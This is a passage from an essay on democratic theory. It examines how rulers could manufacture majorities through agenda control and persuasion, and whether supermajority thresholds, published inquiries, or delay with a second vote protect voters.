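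Mackie also argues that cycles like the one over the war are rare, but Ingham thinks he greatly overstates this. If the choice lies on a single scale, such as a tax rate, and everyone likes compromise, the median voter's favourite rate beats every other. But when such voters divide a budget between three purposes, there is almost never a division that beats all the others. For example, when three people split a dollar by majority vote, two of them can always improve on an equal split by leaving the third with nothing. Mackie cites experiments in which committees settled on an outcome anyway, but Ingham points out that a group can stop voting even though a majority would still prefer something else.

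### How an agenda setter can beat voters who look ahead

The government's two-step escalation works on voters who treat each vote as final. Voters who foresaw the second proposal might reject the first, so earlier theorists thought that foresight protected voters from an agenda setter. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, showed that foresight often fails to protect them if the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote.

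The model has a fixed number of rounds. In each one, the agenda setter makes a proposal and a majority chooses between it and the current default. The winner becomes the new default, and the default after the last round becomes law. Everyone's preferences stay fixed, and nobody can make binding promises.

Their main example has four policies, which could be a mayor's options for an empty site. The mayor proposes policies, and three councillors vote on them.

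| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | Stadium | Mall | Housing | Leave empty |
| Councillor A | Leave empty | Stadium | Mall | Housing |
| Councillor B | Mall | Housing | Leave empty | Stadium |
| Councillor C | Housing | Leave empty | Stadium | Mall |

Suppose there are three rounds and the site starts out empty. In the last round, the mayor will propose the best plan that can beat the default. If the default is still an empty site, that plan is housing. If the default is housing, the mayor can get the mall, and if it is the mall, the stadium.

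With two rounds left, the mayor can make two such moves, so an empty site would end up as a mall and housing would end up as a stadium. In the first round, the mayor proposes housing. The councillors know that voting yes leads to the stadium and voting no leads to the mall. A and C prefer the stadium, so they vote yes. They then approve the mall and the stadium in turn for the same reason. The council ends up with a stadium even though all three councillors would rather have left the site empty.

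A and C could try to agree to reject everything. But in the last round the mayor would offer housing, C's favourite, and C would break the agreement.

The result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. It holds if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. With a finite list of policies, no ties and enough rounds, the setter is certain to get her favourite from any starting point if and only if this condition holds. One round fewer than the number of policies is always enough. If a majority of councillors preferred the mall to the stadium, the condition would fail, and the mall would be the best the mayor could get.

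Manipulability almost always holds when policies vary along three or more dimensions and people judge each policy by its distance from their ideal. It usually fails with only one or two dimensions, so a setter can gain by bundling a simple question with other issues. If she can also offer money or local projects, manipulability holds under any voting rule that gives no single voter a veto. Three rounds are then enough under any threshold up to two thirds.

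The setter's power depends on a deadline and on her sole control of proposals. Ali and colleagues cite other models in which voters can reopen the question forever, which severely limits her power. They also assume that the setter knows what voters want. In *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, Evdokimov (2024) studies a setter who has to learn what voters want from rejected proposals, and finds that under some conditions she can do as well as if she had known all along.

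The theorem is good evidence that approval was already a weak limit in legislatures where one leader controls a crowded agenda. It is much weaker evidence about a referendum with two options. If a majority there opposes the setter's choice, manipulability fails and the setter loses however many times she holds the vote. Kunievsky's model concerns such votes, where a ruler has to change people's minds to win. Easy persuasion therefore weakens approval as a limit in cases where controlling the agenda would not have been enough.

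### Voters who follow their leaders

Research on public opinion gives the sceptics more support. In *Follow the Leader?*, Lenz compared voters' views before and after campaigns, wars, disasters and changes in the economy. Voters judged politicians on performance, but even when an issue became prominent, they rarely switched to the politician who agreed with them. They often chose a politician first and then adopted that politician's views.

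Politicians usually argue for their positions when they announce them, so it is hard to tell whether these voters were deferring to a leader or responding to arguments. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, tested this with eight Democratic state legislators from one Midwestern state, who sent constituents official letters with randomly assigned content. The letters took positions on live issues such as the minimum wage and decriminalising marijuana. The researchers chose positions likely to be unpopular locally, and constituents received letters only on issues where they did not already agree with the legislator.

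The first study involved one legislator and 1,210 voters. The researchers dropped 64 who already agreed with the legislator on all four issues, and randomly assigned the other 1,146 to receive a letter or nothing. A week later, they reached 395 of them by telephone for a survey that seemed unrelated. More than half of those assigned a letter remembered getting something from the legislator that year, compared with 20 percent of the others. The second study, with the other seven legislators, also compared letters that argued at length with letters that gave almost no reasons.

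People who received a letter stating a position were significantly more likely to adopt it, and letters that gave almost no reasons seemed to work as well as the others. Voters who learned that their legislator disagreed with them did not rate the legislator any lower. If this is typical, politicians can often ignore public opinion on an issue and then persuade some of the public to agree with them.

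In WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters' minds, study shows* (2014), Butler predicts larger effects for better-known politicians, such as the president. That may be right, but presidents also have well-known opponents who argue against them. In the study, no opponent answered the legislators' letters, and the follow-up survey measured opinion only about a week later.

Voters will also follow their party only so far. Ingham describes an experiment in which Republicans became more supportive of expanding Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, after reading a fictitious claim that their party backed it. He suggests that they took the party's position as a sign that the policy was compatible with conservatism. If the party backed a massive expansion of welfare, many of them would instead decide that its positions were no longer a good guide. Leaders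 who depend on this trust can move their supporters some way from their usual views, but can't persuade them to accept any policy whatsoever. Before AI, then, rulers had real influence over opinion, but probably not enough to win a majority for whichever of two opposite policies they chose.

### Whether the origin of a preference matters

Disch treats citizens following their leaders as a normal part of representation. Tenants in a city, with different landlords and unrelated complaints, may not see themselves as a group until a politician starts talking about "renters" and their common interest in rent control. On this constructivist account, it makes little sense to ask whether the politician's position matches what renters wanted beforehand. Schumpeter similarly noticed that a group's wishes can stay latent for decades until a leader makes them matter politically.

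A campaign that persuades tenants to want rent control can pass Disch's test of reflexivity if landlords, other parties and dissenting tenants can challenge it. A government that shuts out its critics fails, even if its supporters are sincere. The test can be applied without working out which opinions are authentic. But it can miss the most successful manipulation, which leaves people with no objections to make.

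The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster described how that can happen in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people unconsciously adjust to what they can get. He asks why satisfying such wants should be the standard of a just society, when a lack of options may have produced them. Tenants who have given up on owning a home may sincerely say they don't want one, and they won't object even when invited to.

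Elster suggests a partial check. If people are free both to do something and not to do it, their wish to do it can't simply be an adjustment to having no alternative. This check helps rule out resignation but not propaganda, since a voter who is free to choose either side may still want what a campaign taught him to want. Elster distinguishes adaptation from manipulation and doubts that rulers can deliberately produce the desires that suit them. People often become resigned without anyone planning it. His argument therefore supports the sceptics' claim that preferences were never a pure starting point for politics, but his doubt about deliberate control is less reassuring if persuasion becomes cheap.

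The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Preferences and Politics* (1991) that a democratic government may sometimes override private preferences, particularly those that result from injustice or a lack of opportunity. Laws and available opportunities help to shape what people want, so a state that tries simply to respect existing preferences may be respecting the effects of its own earlier decisions. People may also support as citizens things they don't choose as consumers, such as serious television.

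If the way a preference was formed can weaken the case for the state to act on it, a ruler gains little authority from a majority he manufactured. But rulers could use this argument to dismiss genuine opposition as the product of a rival's propaganda. Disch's test is safer in this respect, because it gives no one the power to decide whose preferences count. It still has to be applied with Elster's warning in mind that a lack of objections may be a sign of resignation.

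### Whether engineered opinion defeats removal too

Riker thought democracy was worth having because voters can "throw the rascals out". Dowding explains that this can work even if an election result doesn't express anyone's will. Politicians have a reason to behave as long as bad ones are more likely to lose office than good ones.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski asks for even less. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), he imagines a country that tosses a possibly biased coin to decide whether its government stays in office. The winners take the larger share of whatever there is to divide and toss the coin again when their term ends. The coin gives rulers no reason to govern well. But the losers may still rather wait for the next toss than fight, and the winners may rather risk losing office than provoke a rebellion.

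Suppose each term's benefits total 1, the winner takes 80 percent of them, and everyone values each term 10 percent less than the one before. If a fair coin toss decides each later term, the current loser can expect a total of 4.7 by waiting. If rebelling would be worth 4, the loser does better to wait unless the incumbent's chance of winning each toss exceeds about 89 percent. A loser who was certain never to win would get only 2 by waiting, and would rebel.

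This is the strongest reason to think that little is lost when rulers engineer opinion. Doing so adds bias to the coin, and peace can survive a lot of bias. But keeping the peace achieves less than constraining rulers. Przeworski also considers incumbents who can change their own odds of re-election and the share they take, and in that case the threat of rebellion restrains them.

Persuasion could weaken that threat as well. The losers wait because they expect a turn, so a ruler who can convince them they have a good chance next time may keep them waiting indefinitely. Przeworski also thinks votes help to prevent violence because each side learns from them how many people might resist it. Manufactured support may be widespread but weak, in which case the losers would submit to a majority that would never have fought for the result.

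Rulers also have more reason to manipulate a vote on whether they stay in power than a vote on a single policy. If the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the shift in opinion, a ruler willing to move opinion by 10 points to win one policy would be willing to move it by 20 to keep an office worth four times as much, and few incumbents trail by that much.

However, persuading people that a government has done well may be harder than persuading them to accept its policies. The voters Lenz studied adopted their leaders' positions but still judged the leaders' performance. A president may get supporters to back a tariff by endorsing it, yet find it much harder to convince them that prices haven't risen. As Lippmann recognised, this difficulty constrains rulers only where voters can see the results for themselves.

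Przeworski's evidence on the survival of democracies suggests that lasting dominance by one party or leader endangers them. Democracies were more likely to collapse when one party held over two thirds of the seats in the legislature, and were most stable when the head of government changed about every two to five years. Presidents who could run again won two times out of three, and most presidents who left office did so because of term limits. A term limit removes a ruler whatever the public thinks, so a ruler who can sway opinion can stay only by persuading people to repeal or ignore the limit.

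Przeworski's *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* sets a minimal requirement, that people are free to choose and remove their governments. Voters formally keep that freedom even if their ruler can always talk them out of using it. But engineered opinion then defeats the minimalist defence too, because the ruler need not fear an election and opponents who realise this have no reason to wait for one.

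## The case for requiring more than a majority

If a ruler can manufacture a bare majority, one response is to require a larger one. The arguments for supermajority rules mostly depend on people knowing what they want and refusing what would hurt them. Some of those arguments fail if a ruler can change what people want, although a higher threshold still makes consent harder to manufacture.

### External costs and decision costs

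The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for requiring more than a majority in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked what voting rule a person would choose for a group before knowing which of its decisions he would win or lose. They argue in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* that the cost of a collective activity to an individual depends on how the group makes its decisions.

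Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains "external costs" as the costs people expect to bear when collective decisions go against them, such as a tax for a stadium they will never visit. These costs fall as the approval threshold rises, because a proposal then needs the consent of more of the people it might hurt. Under unanimity they fall to zero, since anyone who expects to lose can refuse. Decision costs, the time and effort of reaching agreement, rise with the threshold, so a government that needed every citizen's agreement would do very little.

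The best threshold is the one that minimises the sum of the two costs, and nothing in the argument favours setting it at one half. Buchanan and Tullock start from unanimity, and in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, they treat decision costs as the only rational economic reason to accept less. The best threshold may also lie at an extreme. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) points out that if the total cost curve bends the opposite way from the one Buchanan and Tullock drew, people should either insist on unanimity or leave the matter to private action.

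Easier persuasion would change both external costs and decision costs. Suppose, for illustration, that external costs are 100 × (1 − q)² and decision costs are 50 × q², where q is the share of people who must approve. The total is lowest when q is two thirds, so that is the best threshold. If leaders can persuade holdouts more easily and decision costs halve, the best threshold rises to 80 percent. But external costs vanish at unanimity only if people refuse whatever would hurt them. Suppose leaders can also persuade people to accept losses, so that external costs become 50 + 50 × (1 − q)² and never fall below 50. With decision costs still halved, the best threshold returns to two thirds. People would have no reason to change their original two-thirds rule, but their total costs would have doubled from 33 to 67.

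### Better laws

The American legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport defend supermajority rules for the results they produce. In Law & Liberty's *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution*, Rappaport argues that the US Constitution is predominantly supermajoritarian, though some readers think its main purpose is majority rule and others think it is individual rights. Some clauses explicitly require two-thirds or three-quarters majorities. An ordinary law has to pass two differently elected houses and usually get past the president, which tends to take more than a bare majority of public support. Even the guarantees of individual rights work as supermajority rules, because overriding them requires a constitutional amendment.

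McGinnis and Rappaport favour supermajority rules only for certain decisions. Rappaport explains in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* that they favour one for spending because special interests push disproportionately for spending laws, and a higher threshold offsets that pressure. They favour one for constitutional provisions because these last a long time and are hard to remove, so they need to be better than ordinary laws. Baker and Dinkin, responding to their work, agree that federal spending keeps growing and becoming less efficient, but note that a supermajority rule would make decisions harder to reach.

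A ruler who can persuade the public cheaply resembles a special interest with a very large budget, so the argument about spending seems to apply. The argument about quality is more fragile because it depends on good proposals attracting more support than bad ones. In Kunievsky's model, moving opinion costs the same whether the policy is good or bad. If that is right, a two-thirds vote may be evidence of how much the ruler wanted the policy and how cheaply he could win support for it.

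### The 64 percent rule

Supermajority rules can also prevent the cycles that worried Riker, in which a majority always prefers some alternative to whatever policy is in place. In *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991), Caplin and Nalebuff gave conditions under which one policy cannot be beaten if a rival needs 64 percent of the vote. This extended a result from their *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Econometrica, 1988).

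Each voter can be represented as a point on a map, where one direction might stand for tax and another for defence spending. Voters prefer policies closer to their own point. If a rival is proposed to the policy at the average of all the points, it wins only the voters on its own side of the line halfway between the two. If opinion has a single peak and thins out smoothly around it, that side holds at most about 63.2 percent of voters, however many issues the map covers. Under a 64 percent rule, therefore, no rival can replace the policy at the average.

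The result depends on that single peak. Suppose a persuader splits the public into three equal camps at the corners of a triangle. Any two camps prefer the policy halfway between them to the average position at the center, and together they have 67 percent of the vote. Another pair of camps can then pass a different policy, and so on around the triangle. A government that controls the agenda could take this public through a cycle of policies under a 64 percent rule, as it could under simple majority.

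A somewhat higher threshold would prevent this particular cycle, but cycles can still arise if there are more camps. MacIver (2017) shows that with N options and no limit on how opinion divides, preventing cycles requires a threshold of 1 − 1/N, which is 90 percent for ten options. An even split over a single yes-or-no question, as in Kunievsky's model, creates no cycle. To produce a cycle under the 64 percent rule, a ruler would have to create several camps that disagree about several issues.

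### How much more a higher threshold costs a persuader

Kunievsky's cost formula shows how much protection a higher threshold adds when a ruler moves opinion directly. Suppose 45 percent of the public truly supports a policy, the ruler would gain H = 1 from it, and persuasion costs k times the square of the shift in opinion.

Under simple majority, the ruler needs a shift of 5 points, which costs 0.0025k and is worthwhile once k falls below 400. Under a two-thirds rule, the ruler needs a shift of almost 22 points, which costs about 0.047k and is worthwhile once k falls below about 21. The cost of persuasion must therefore fall by a factor of about 19 before the two-thirds rule fails too. This assumes that cost rises with the square of the shift. If cost were proportional to the shift, the factor would be only about 4.3. If the cost of persuasion halved every year, the two-thirds rule would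 outlast simple majority by about four years under the squared assumption and about two under the proportional one.

The factor also depends heavily on how much support the policy has to begin with.

| True support | Simple majority fails when k is below | Two thirds fails when k is below | Extra fall in cost needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 10,000 | 32 | 312 times |
| 45% | 400 | 21 | 19 times |
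| 30% | 25 | 7.4 | 3.4 times |
| 10% | 6.3 | 3.1 | 2 times |

The higher threshold adds the most protection when the public is almost evenly divided, and the least against policies that nearly everyone opposes. Either rule blocks those policies until persuasion becomes very cheap, and then both rules fail at nearly the same time.

A ruler with more to gain from a policy will go further to win approval for it. One who would gain 19 instead of 1 would find it worthwhile to get the policy past a two-thirds rule even at k = 400. Constitutions often keep their highest thresholds for questions such as how long a president may serve, where the higher threshold may only offset the higher stakes.

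Supermajority rules also create a need for persuasion where simple majority would not. If 55 percent of people truly want a policy, a government under a two-thirds rule has to win over another 12 percent of the public or give up. Although the rule raises the cost of manufacturing consent, it lowers the cost of turning the public against a popular policy. If 75 percent support a tax on a wealthy industry, the industry must move opinion by 25 points to block it under simple majority, but by only about 8 under a two-thirds rule, at a ninth of the cost.

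### What happens after the first victory

A ruler who expects to stay in power will not need to do the extra persuasion every time. Kunievsky considers only a threshold of one half, so the derivation below extends the model and is not a result from the paper. Suppose policy 1 passes when support for it is above q, policy 0 passes when that support is below q, and the ruler chooses when it is exactly q.

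Kunievsky's argument for a single ruler does not require the approval threshold, q, to be one half. The cost of persuasion depends only on how far opinion is moved, and the ruler's benefit depends only on whether support reaches q. The ruler therefore either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards q. Once support reaches q, the ruler keeps it there and gets the preferred policy in every period without further spending.

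Under a two-thirds rule, the ruler holds support for policy 1 near two thirds, which leaves the public slightly less divided than an even split would. A ruler who starts with 55 percent support may even have a reason to build agreement. But the ruler is just as free as under simple majority, because the higher threshold mainly raises the cost of reaching it the first time. At k = 10 and with 45 percent support at the start, that cost is 0.025 under simple majority and 0.47 under a two-thirds rule. After that, the cost is zero under both rules.

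Patient rulers will accept a higher cost to shift opinion. Suppose the ruler is equally likely to want either policy in each term and values each term 10 percent less than the one before. Reaching two thirds now brings an immediate benefit of 1. It also lets him win in the half of later terms when he wants policy 1 and would otherwise have lost, which is worth 4.5 today. The total gain of 5.5 makes the shift worthwhile once k falls below about 117, well before it reaches 21. He could also move opinion in steps. Because the cost rises as the square of the shift, four equal steps have a quarter of the total cost of a single shift, but they take longer.

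If opinion drifts back between campaigns, as Bowles's account of cultural change suggests it might, the ruler has to keep paying to restore support. This recurring cost may be small, though. Suppose a campaign raises support from 45 percent to two thirds, and a tenth of that gain is lost each term. At k = 10, regaining the lost support costs about 0.005, against a benefit of 1.

### When a higher threshold produces better evidence

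A ruler who can influence only what voters learn faces a different problem, and here a higher threshold can do more than raise the price. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, studied a politician who wants a proposal approved and can run a public test of it, such as a pilot scheme. As in other models of Bayesian persuasion, voters know how she designed the test. In the simplest example there are three voters and three equally likely states of the world. Rejecting the proposal gives everyone zero, and approving it gives these payoffs:

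| Voter | State a | State b | State c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

Approval always helps one voter and hurts two. Without a test, each voter expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. If the test revealed the exact state, the two losers would vote no. The politician instead designs a test that rules out only one state. If voters learn that the state is not c, A and B each have an even chance of being the winner. Each expects to gain 0.05, so they vote yes and outvote C. If the test rules out a or b, a different pair votes yes. The proposal always passes without the politician lying, and each voter loses 0.3 on average over all the possible results.

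A unanimity rule blocks the proposal. The three voters' payoffs add up to −0.9 in every state, so whatever the voters learn, at least one expects to lose and votes no. A two-thirds rule would not have blocked it, because two votes out of three are already two thirds.

The same trick works against even higher thresholds in a larger public. Suppose there are ten equal groups, and approval gives 8.1 to each member of one group and −1 to everyone else. If a test rules out one group as the winner, people in the other nine each have a one-in-nine chance of gaining 8.1 and otherwise lose 1, a gamble just worth taking. Ninety percent of the public then approves a proposal that leaves the public worse off on average.

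The trick depends on voters wanting different things. A higher threshold works better when voters agree on what would make a proposal good and differ only in how much proof they need. Suppose the lenient inquiry concerns a policy with a 30 percent chance of working. Half the voters will approve if they are at least 50 percent sure it works, two thirds if they are at least 60 percent sure, and all of them if they are at least 75 percent sure. The ruler designs the inquiry to be just convincing enough to win approval.

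| Rule | Confidence needed | Chance of approval | Share of bad policies approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| Two thirds | 60% | 50% | 29% |
| Unanimity | 75% | 40% | 14% |

A policy that would work passes under all three rules. The higher thresholds make the ruler run a stricter inquiry, so fewer bad policies pass.

Alonso and Câmara show when voters will want a higher threshold. If a simple majority would reject the proposal without a test, then a majority of voters do at least as well under unanimity as under simple majority. If voters also agree on which states of the world make the proposal better, a majority do at least as well under any supermajority rule. And if they would all vote the same way once they knew the truth, raising the threshold, even to unanimity, leaves no voter worse off. The case for a higher threshold is weaker when a majority would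 approve without any test, because a high threshold may then block a proposal most voters want.

If voters would agree once they knew the truth, they would do even better to require a fully informative test and then decide by simple majority. But they would struggle to keep to this requirement, and it would be harder to enforce than a voting threshold. If the politician ran a fairly good test with an encouraging result, the majority would want to approve anyway, and the minority would find it hard to prove in court that the test was inadequate.

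Earlier research on voters who hold private information concluded that requiring unanimity is uniquely bad because it wastes what they know. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* shows that this conclusion depends on assuming the proposal would be the same under any voting rule.

### When the threshold makes no difference

A persuader who can send messages privately may not need to provide better evidence. In *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, Heese and Lauermann (2019) studied a large electorate choosing between policies A and B. Most voters want A in one state of the world, α, and B in the other, β, though they differ in how sure of the state they need to be. A few are partisans who always vote the same way. Each voter has some weak private information about the state. Without a persuader, a large election almost always picks the policy that a majority would choose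 if everyone knew the state, because the votes combine many pieces of private information.

Heese and Lauermann prove that a persuader can overturn this. Whatever outcome he wants in each state of the world, even the wrong policy every time, he can send voters extra messages that make it nearly certain in some equilibrium, meaning a pattern of voting in which no voter would gain by changing how they vote. The messages must be private and correlated with each other. Public messages fail because the voters' own information would still add up to the right answer, and independent private messages fail too.

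To get the wrong policy each time, he almost always sends everyone the truth, which is message a in state α and message b in state β. On rare occasions he sends nearly everyone a meaningless message, z, and sends a few people the reverse of the truth. Voters know about this arrangement but can't tell which kind of occasion they are in.

A voter who receives a then reasons that her vote matters only if the others are tied. Ties are much more likely when most people have received z, because poorly informed voters split more evenly. With 1,000 other voters, a tie is about 600 million times as likely if each has a 51 percent chance of supporting A as it is if each has a 60 percent chance. So if her vote matters, this is probably one of the rare occasions when most people have received z, and her message is probably false. She therefore votes as if the state were β. But on most occasions everyone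 has received the true message and reasons the same way, so together they elect the wrong policy.

The scepticism that limits a persuader facing a single voter gives little protection here. On average, a rational voter's beliefs after hearing a message must match her beliefs before it. But these voters act on what they would believe if the vote were tied. Since ties are rare, the persuader can make those beliefs almost anything without changing the average.

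Raising the threshold does not help. Heese and Lauermann show that the same messages work under any threshold that would let A pass in state α and fail in state β if everyone knew the truth. The persuader does not need to know the threshold. Suppose 20 percent of voters would oppose A whatever they learned. A threshold above 80 percent would stop the persuader from getting A through, but it would also stop A when nearly everyone else had good reason to want it.

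The persuader's success isn't guaranteed, because the same messages also allow an equilibrium in which voters get the right policy. Heese and Lauermann argue that the manipulated equilibrium is plausible because it requires simpler behaviour from voters who receive a or b. They just treat the message as unreliable and vote accordingly. But voters must still think about what a tie would reveal. Shareholders or committee members may do that, but probably few voters in a national referendum do. Even so, in one numerical example with 199 voters, the persuader almost always succeeds although 40 percent of them ignore ties and vote on their information alone. In another, with only 11 voters, his preferred policy wins 93 percent of the time.

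The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they differ in what voters can see. In Alonso and Câmara's model, everyone sees the same test result. Voters can predict each other's votes, so they have nothing to learn from a tie. They also have no information of their own, and the politician knows exactly what each of them wants. To win more votes, she has to produce a result that convinces more people. Heese and Lauermann's persuader knows less about the voters, but he can leave each of them unsure what the others have heard.

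A higher threshold therefore helps more against a published inquiry than against messages that only their recipients see. Kunievsky expects AI to make personalised political messages cheap. If it does, requiring campaigns to publish everything they send might protect voters more than raising the threshold.

### The objection from equality

In *Counting the Many*, Schwartzberg (2014) argues that supermajority rules cannot cure the faults of majority rule and add faults of their own. Supermajority rules began, in papal elections and elsewhere, as a way to avoid the ruinous deadlock that requiring unanimity could cause. People have come to see them as a remedy for majority rule only in the past two centuries or so.

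Schwartzberg objects to supermajority rules mainly because she thinks democracies owe equal respect to each citizen's judgment. Under a two-thirds rule, one vote against counts as much as two in favour. In 2005, British Columbia held a referendum on a new voting system that a citizens' assembly had designed. The proposal won 57.7 percent of the vote and a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, but it failed because the government had required 60 percent. Schwartzberg thinks the proposal's supporters had a reason to object to the procedure itself. She allows exceptions, such as juries, where a bias towards one outcome is morally justified.

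She also doubts that the bias protects the people it is supposed to. Any minority that is large enough can use a minority veto, including a powerful one. Opponents of civil rights laws in the United States used the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a vote, to defend segregation.

In *More on Supermajority Rules*, Rappaport answers a version of the equality objection that rests on a theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May, which shows that only majority rule meets four conditions. Two of these are treating all voters alike and treating both outcomes alike. Supermajority rules meet the first but fail the second, since they favour the existing law. Rappaport accepts this and says it shows only that such rules need a justification. It is sensible for people who know they tend to overeat to make it harder for themselves to decide to eat, and a country that tends to overspend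 can do the same with its budget. Rappaport and McGinnis add in their encyclopedia entry, *Supermajority Rules*, that if a higher threshold limits special interests, it may bring people's influence closer to equal.

Manufactured consent strengthens this reply. If a ruler has produced a fifth of the votes for a policy, counting every vote equally gives the ruler far more influence than anyone else. But a higher threshold discounts all votes for change, including the sincere ones. It corrects for persuasion only if the persuaders are mostly on the side of change. When a wealthy group wants to keep the law as it is, the threshold adds to its existing advantage. Rappaport's argument about spending therefore supports a higher threshold for spending but gives little support for one on other subjects.

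Schwartzberg accepts that constitutions need some stability and would achieve it through what she calls "complex-majoritarian institutions", which give citizens time to form considered judgments before a decision by simple majority. One example is requiring a constitutional amendment to win two majority votes in the legislature at separate times and then be ratified. Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, objects that this also favours the existing law. It does, but a required delay does not let 40 percent of voters permanently defeat the other 60 percent.

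### Protecting what has already passed

Entrenchment is a more serious problem when opinion is easy to change, because many supermajority rules apply to repeal as well as enactment. Suppose a ruler raises support for a constitutional amendment from 45 percent to two thirds, wins the vote and stops campaigning, and support then falls back to 45 percent. If repeal takes a simple majority, the 55 percent who oppose the amendment can remove it. A two-thirds rule would protect it indefinitely, even though the ruler needed the manufactured support only on the day of the vote.

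Even if a true majority opposed the amendment, they would need to win over another 12 percent of the public to repeal it, and they would have to manufacture consent themselves to do so.

When rival rulers take turns in power, a high threshold for repeal also protects policies that a ruler would otherwise have to protect by building extra support. In Kunievsky's model with two rival rulers, at k = 10, the first must raise support for a policy to 82 percent under majority rule before the second will leave it alone. If passage and repeal both take two thirds, the second ruler has to push support from two thirds to below one third to repeal a policy that only just passed. That shift of 33 points is slightly more than the second ruler would find worthwhile, so the policy stays in place without any extra support.

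The same rule does restrain a ruler who keeps changing his mind. When q was the only threshold, he could hold opinion at q and choose either policy at no cost. If each reversal needs two thirds, he has to move opinion by 33 points every time, at a cost of k/9. This is a better defence of supermajority rules than the cost they add to the first crossing. But a ruler who wants one lasting change, such as the end of term limits, never incurs the cost of a reversal.

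McGinnis and Rappaport defend entrenchment by arguing that the provisions it protects had to pass the same demanding test that repeal must pass, so they should be good. This argument holds only if the test was sound on the day of the vote. In a parliament, the test may not measure public support, because a party can win two thirds of the seats with a much smaller share of the vote, as Hungary's Fidesz did in 2010.

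Entrenchment can also grow without any change in the law. *Amending the Constitution* (Dixon and Holden 2009) shows that the amendment rule in the US Constitution has become harder to satisfy as the voting bodies have grown. The first House of Representatives had 65 seats, and today's has 435. If each member independently has a 60 percent chance of supporting an amendment, the smaller House reaches two thirds about one time in eight, and the larger about one time in 400. This is because chance differences between members almost cancel out in a large body. The effect of a campaign that moves everyone in the same direction does not cancel out, so growth is a weaker obstacle to a coordinated campaign than to agreement by chance.

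One possible remedy is to require two thirds to pass a measure but only half to repeal it. The ruler in the first example would then have to keep support above one half for as long as opponents could call a vote. Opponents would need their own right to call one, since the ruler would have no reason to do so. However, a temporary majority, manufactured or sincere, could repeal a bill of rights as easily as a power grab. Repeal would also be no help with decisions that no vote can undo, such as going to war.

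## The case for delay and a second vote

Unlike a supermajority rule, which tests how many people back a proposal on a single day, a cooling-off period tests whether they still back it some months later. It need not raise the approval threshold, so a proposal with lasting support from 51 percent of the public can still pass. A ruler who has manufactured a 51 percent majority needs it to last until the second vote, or has to manufacture it again.

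### What the wait is for

The oldest argument for delay is that fear and anger usually subside by themselves, even if nobody learns anything new. A legislature that votes on police powers the day after a bombing may grant powers that its members would refuse in a calmer month. Delay does much less against lasting passions, such as an old hatred between two regions.

Delay also gives voters time to learn more. The forged recording in Slovakia's 2023 election appeared days before the vote, leaving little time for corrections to reach people who had heard it. A confirming vote three months later would have given journalists time to expose it. But while a wait before a law takes effect produces arguments and documents, voters can't see what the law does until it is in force. In Lippmann's example, a nation learns the effects of higher freight rates by charging them, which railways can't do while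 the rates await a second vote.

Finally, opponents need time to organise. A government decides when to announce a proposal and can prepare its campaign in private, so its opponents start late. A compulsory wait reduces the government's head start, but it also gives an industry that wants to defeat a good proposal more time to organise.

In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (2007), the American legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Eric Posner argue that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content, and that rules about timing can improve deliberation and make it harder for legislators to serve themselves at voters' expense. Such a rule can delay the vote on a law or the date it takes effect. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, Congress may vote to change its own pay at any time, but the change takes effect only after the next House election.

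Delaying a policy's effect can weaken a ruler's motive to manufacture support for it. If the ruler has only an even chance of still being in office when the policy takes effect, its expected value to the ruler halves. In Kunievsky's model, if the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the shift in opinion, the largest shift worth making then shrinks by about 29 percent. Delay doesn't test whether support lasts, however, because the ruler still needs approval only once.

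### Ulysses and the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any order he gives while he can hear them. Jon Elster made the story a standard model of rational self-control in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Constitutions look like a political version of it, in which a calm majority restrains the agitated majority it expects to become.

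In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster reconsidered his comparison between a constitution and Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. A society is made up of different people, so those who write a constitution are often restraining someone else, such as a rival party or the next generation. Elster cites the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who used to say that in politics people only try to bind others. The framers may not be calm either, since countries tend to write constitutions during upheavals. A society also has no outsider to enforce the restraint, as Ulysses's crew did for him.

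The first two doubts seem less damaging to delay than to an outright ban. A waiting period restrains every later government in the same way and leaves the final choice open, so a faction gains less by imposing one on its rivals. It also doesn't require the framers to have been wise about any particular policy. The lack of anyone outside the majority to enforce the wait is a bigger problem, because a majority that can pass a policy may also be able to abolish the wait. El Salvador's governing party abolished the country's second-vote requirement in 2025.

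A delay before a second vote may not undo manufactured consent, because the ruler can keep shaping public opinion until that vote. Ulysses did not face this problem because he knew that the Sirens' song would stop once his ship had passed the island.

### How Sweden amends its constitution

Sweden has long required a second vote to amend its constitution. To change any of the four constitutional laws, its parliament, the Riksdag, must approve the same wording twice, with a parliamentary election in between. The Riksdag first adopts the proposal as "pending", and the newly elected Riksdag then decides whether to adopt it for good. According to the Riksdag's *Vilande grundlagsändringar* (2026), the aim is to protect democracy by leaving time for reflection and making sure that members have thought through the consequences.

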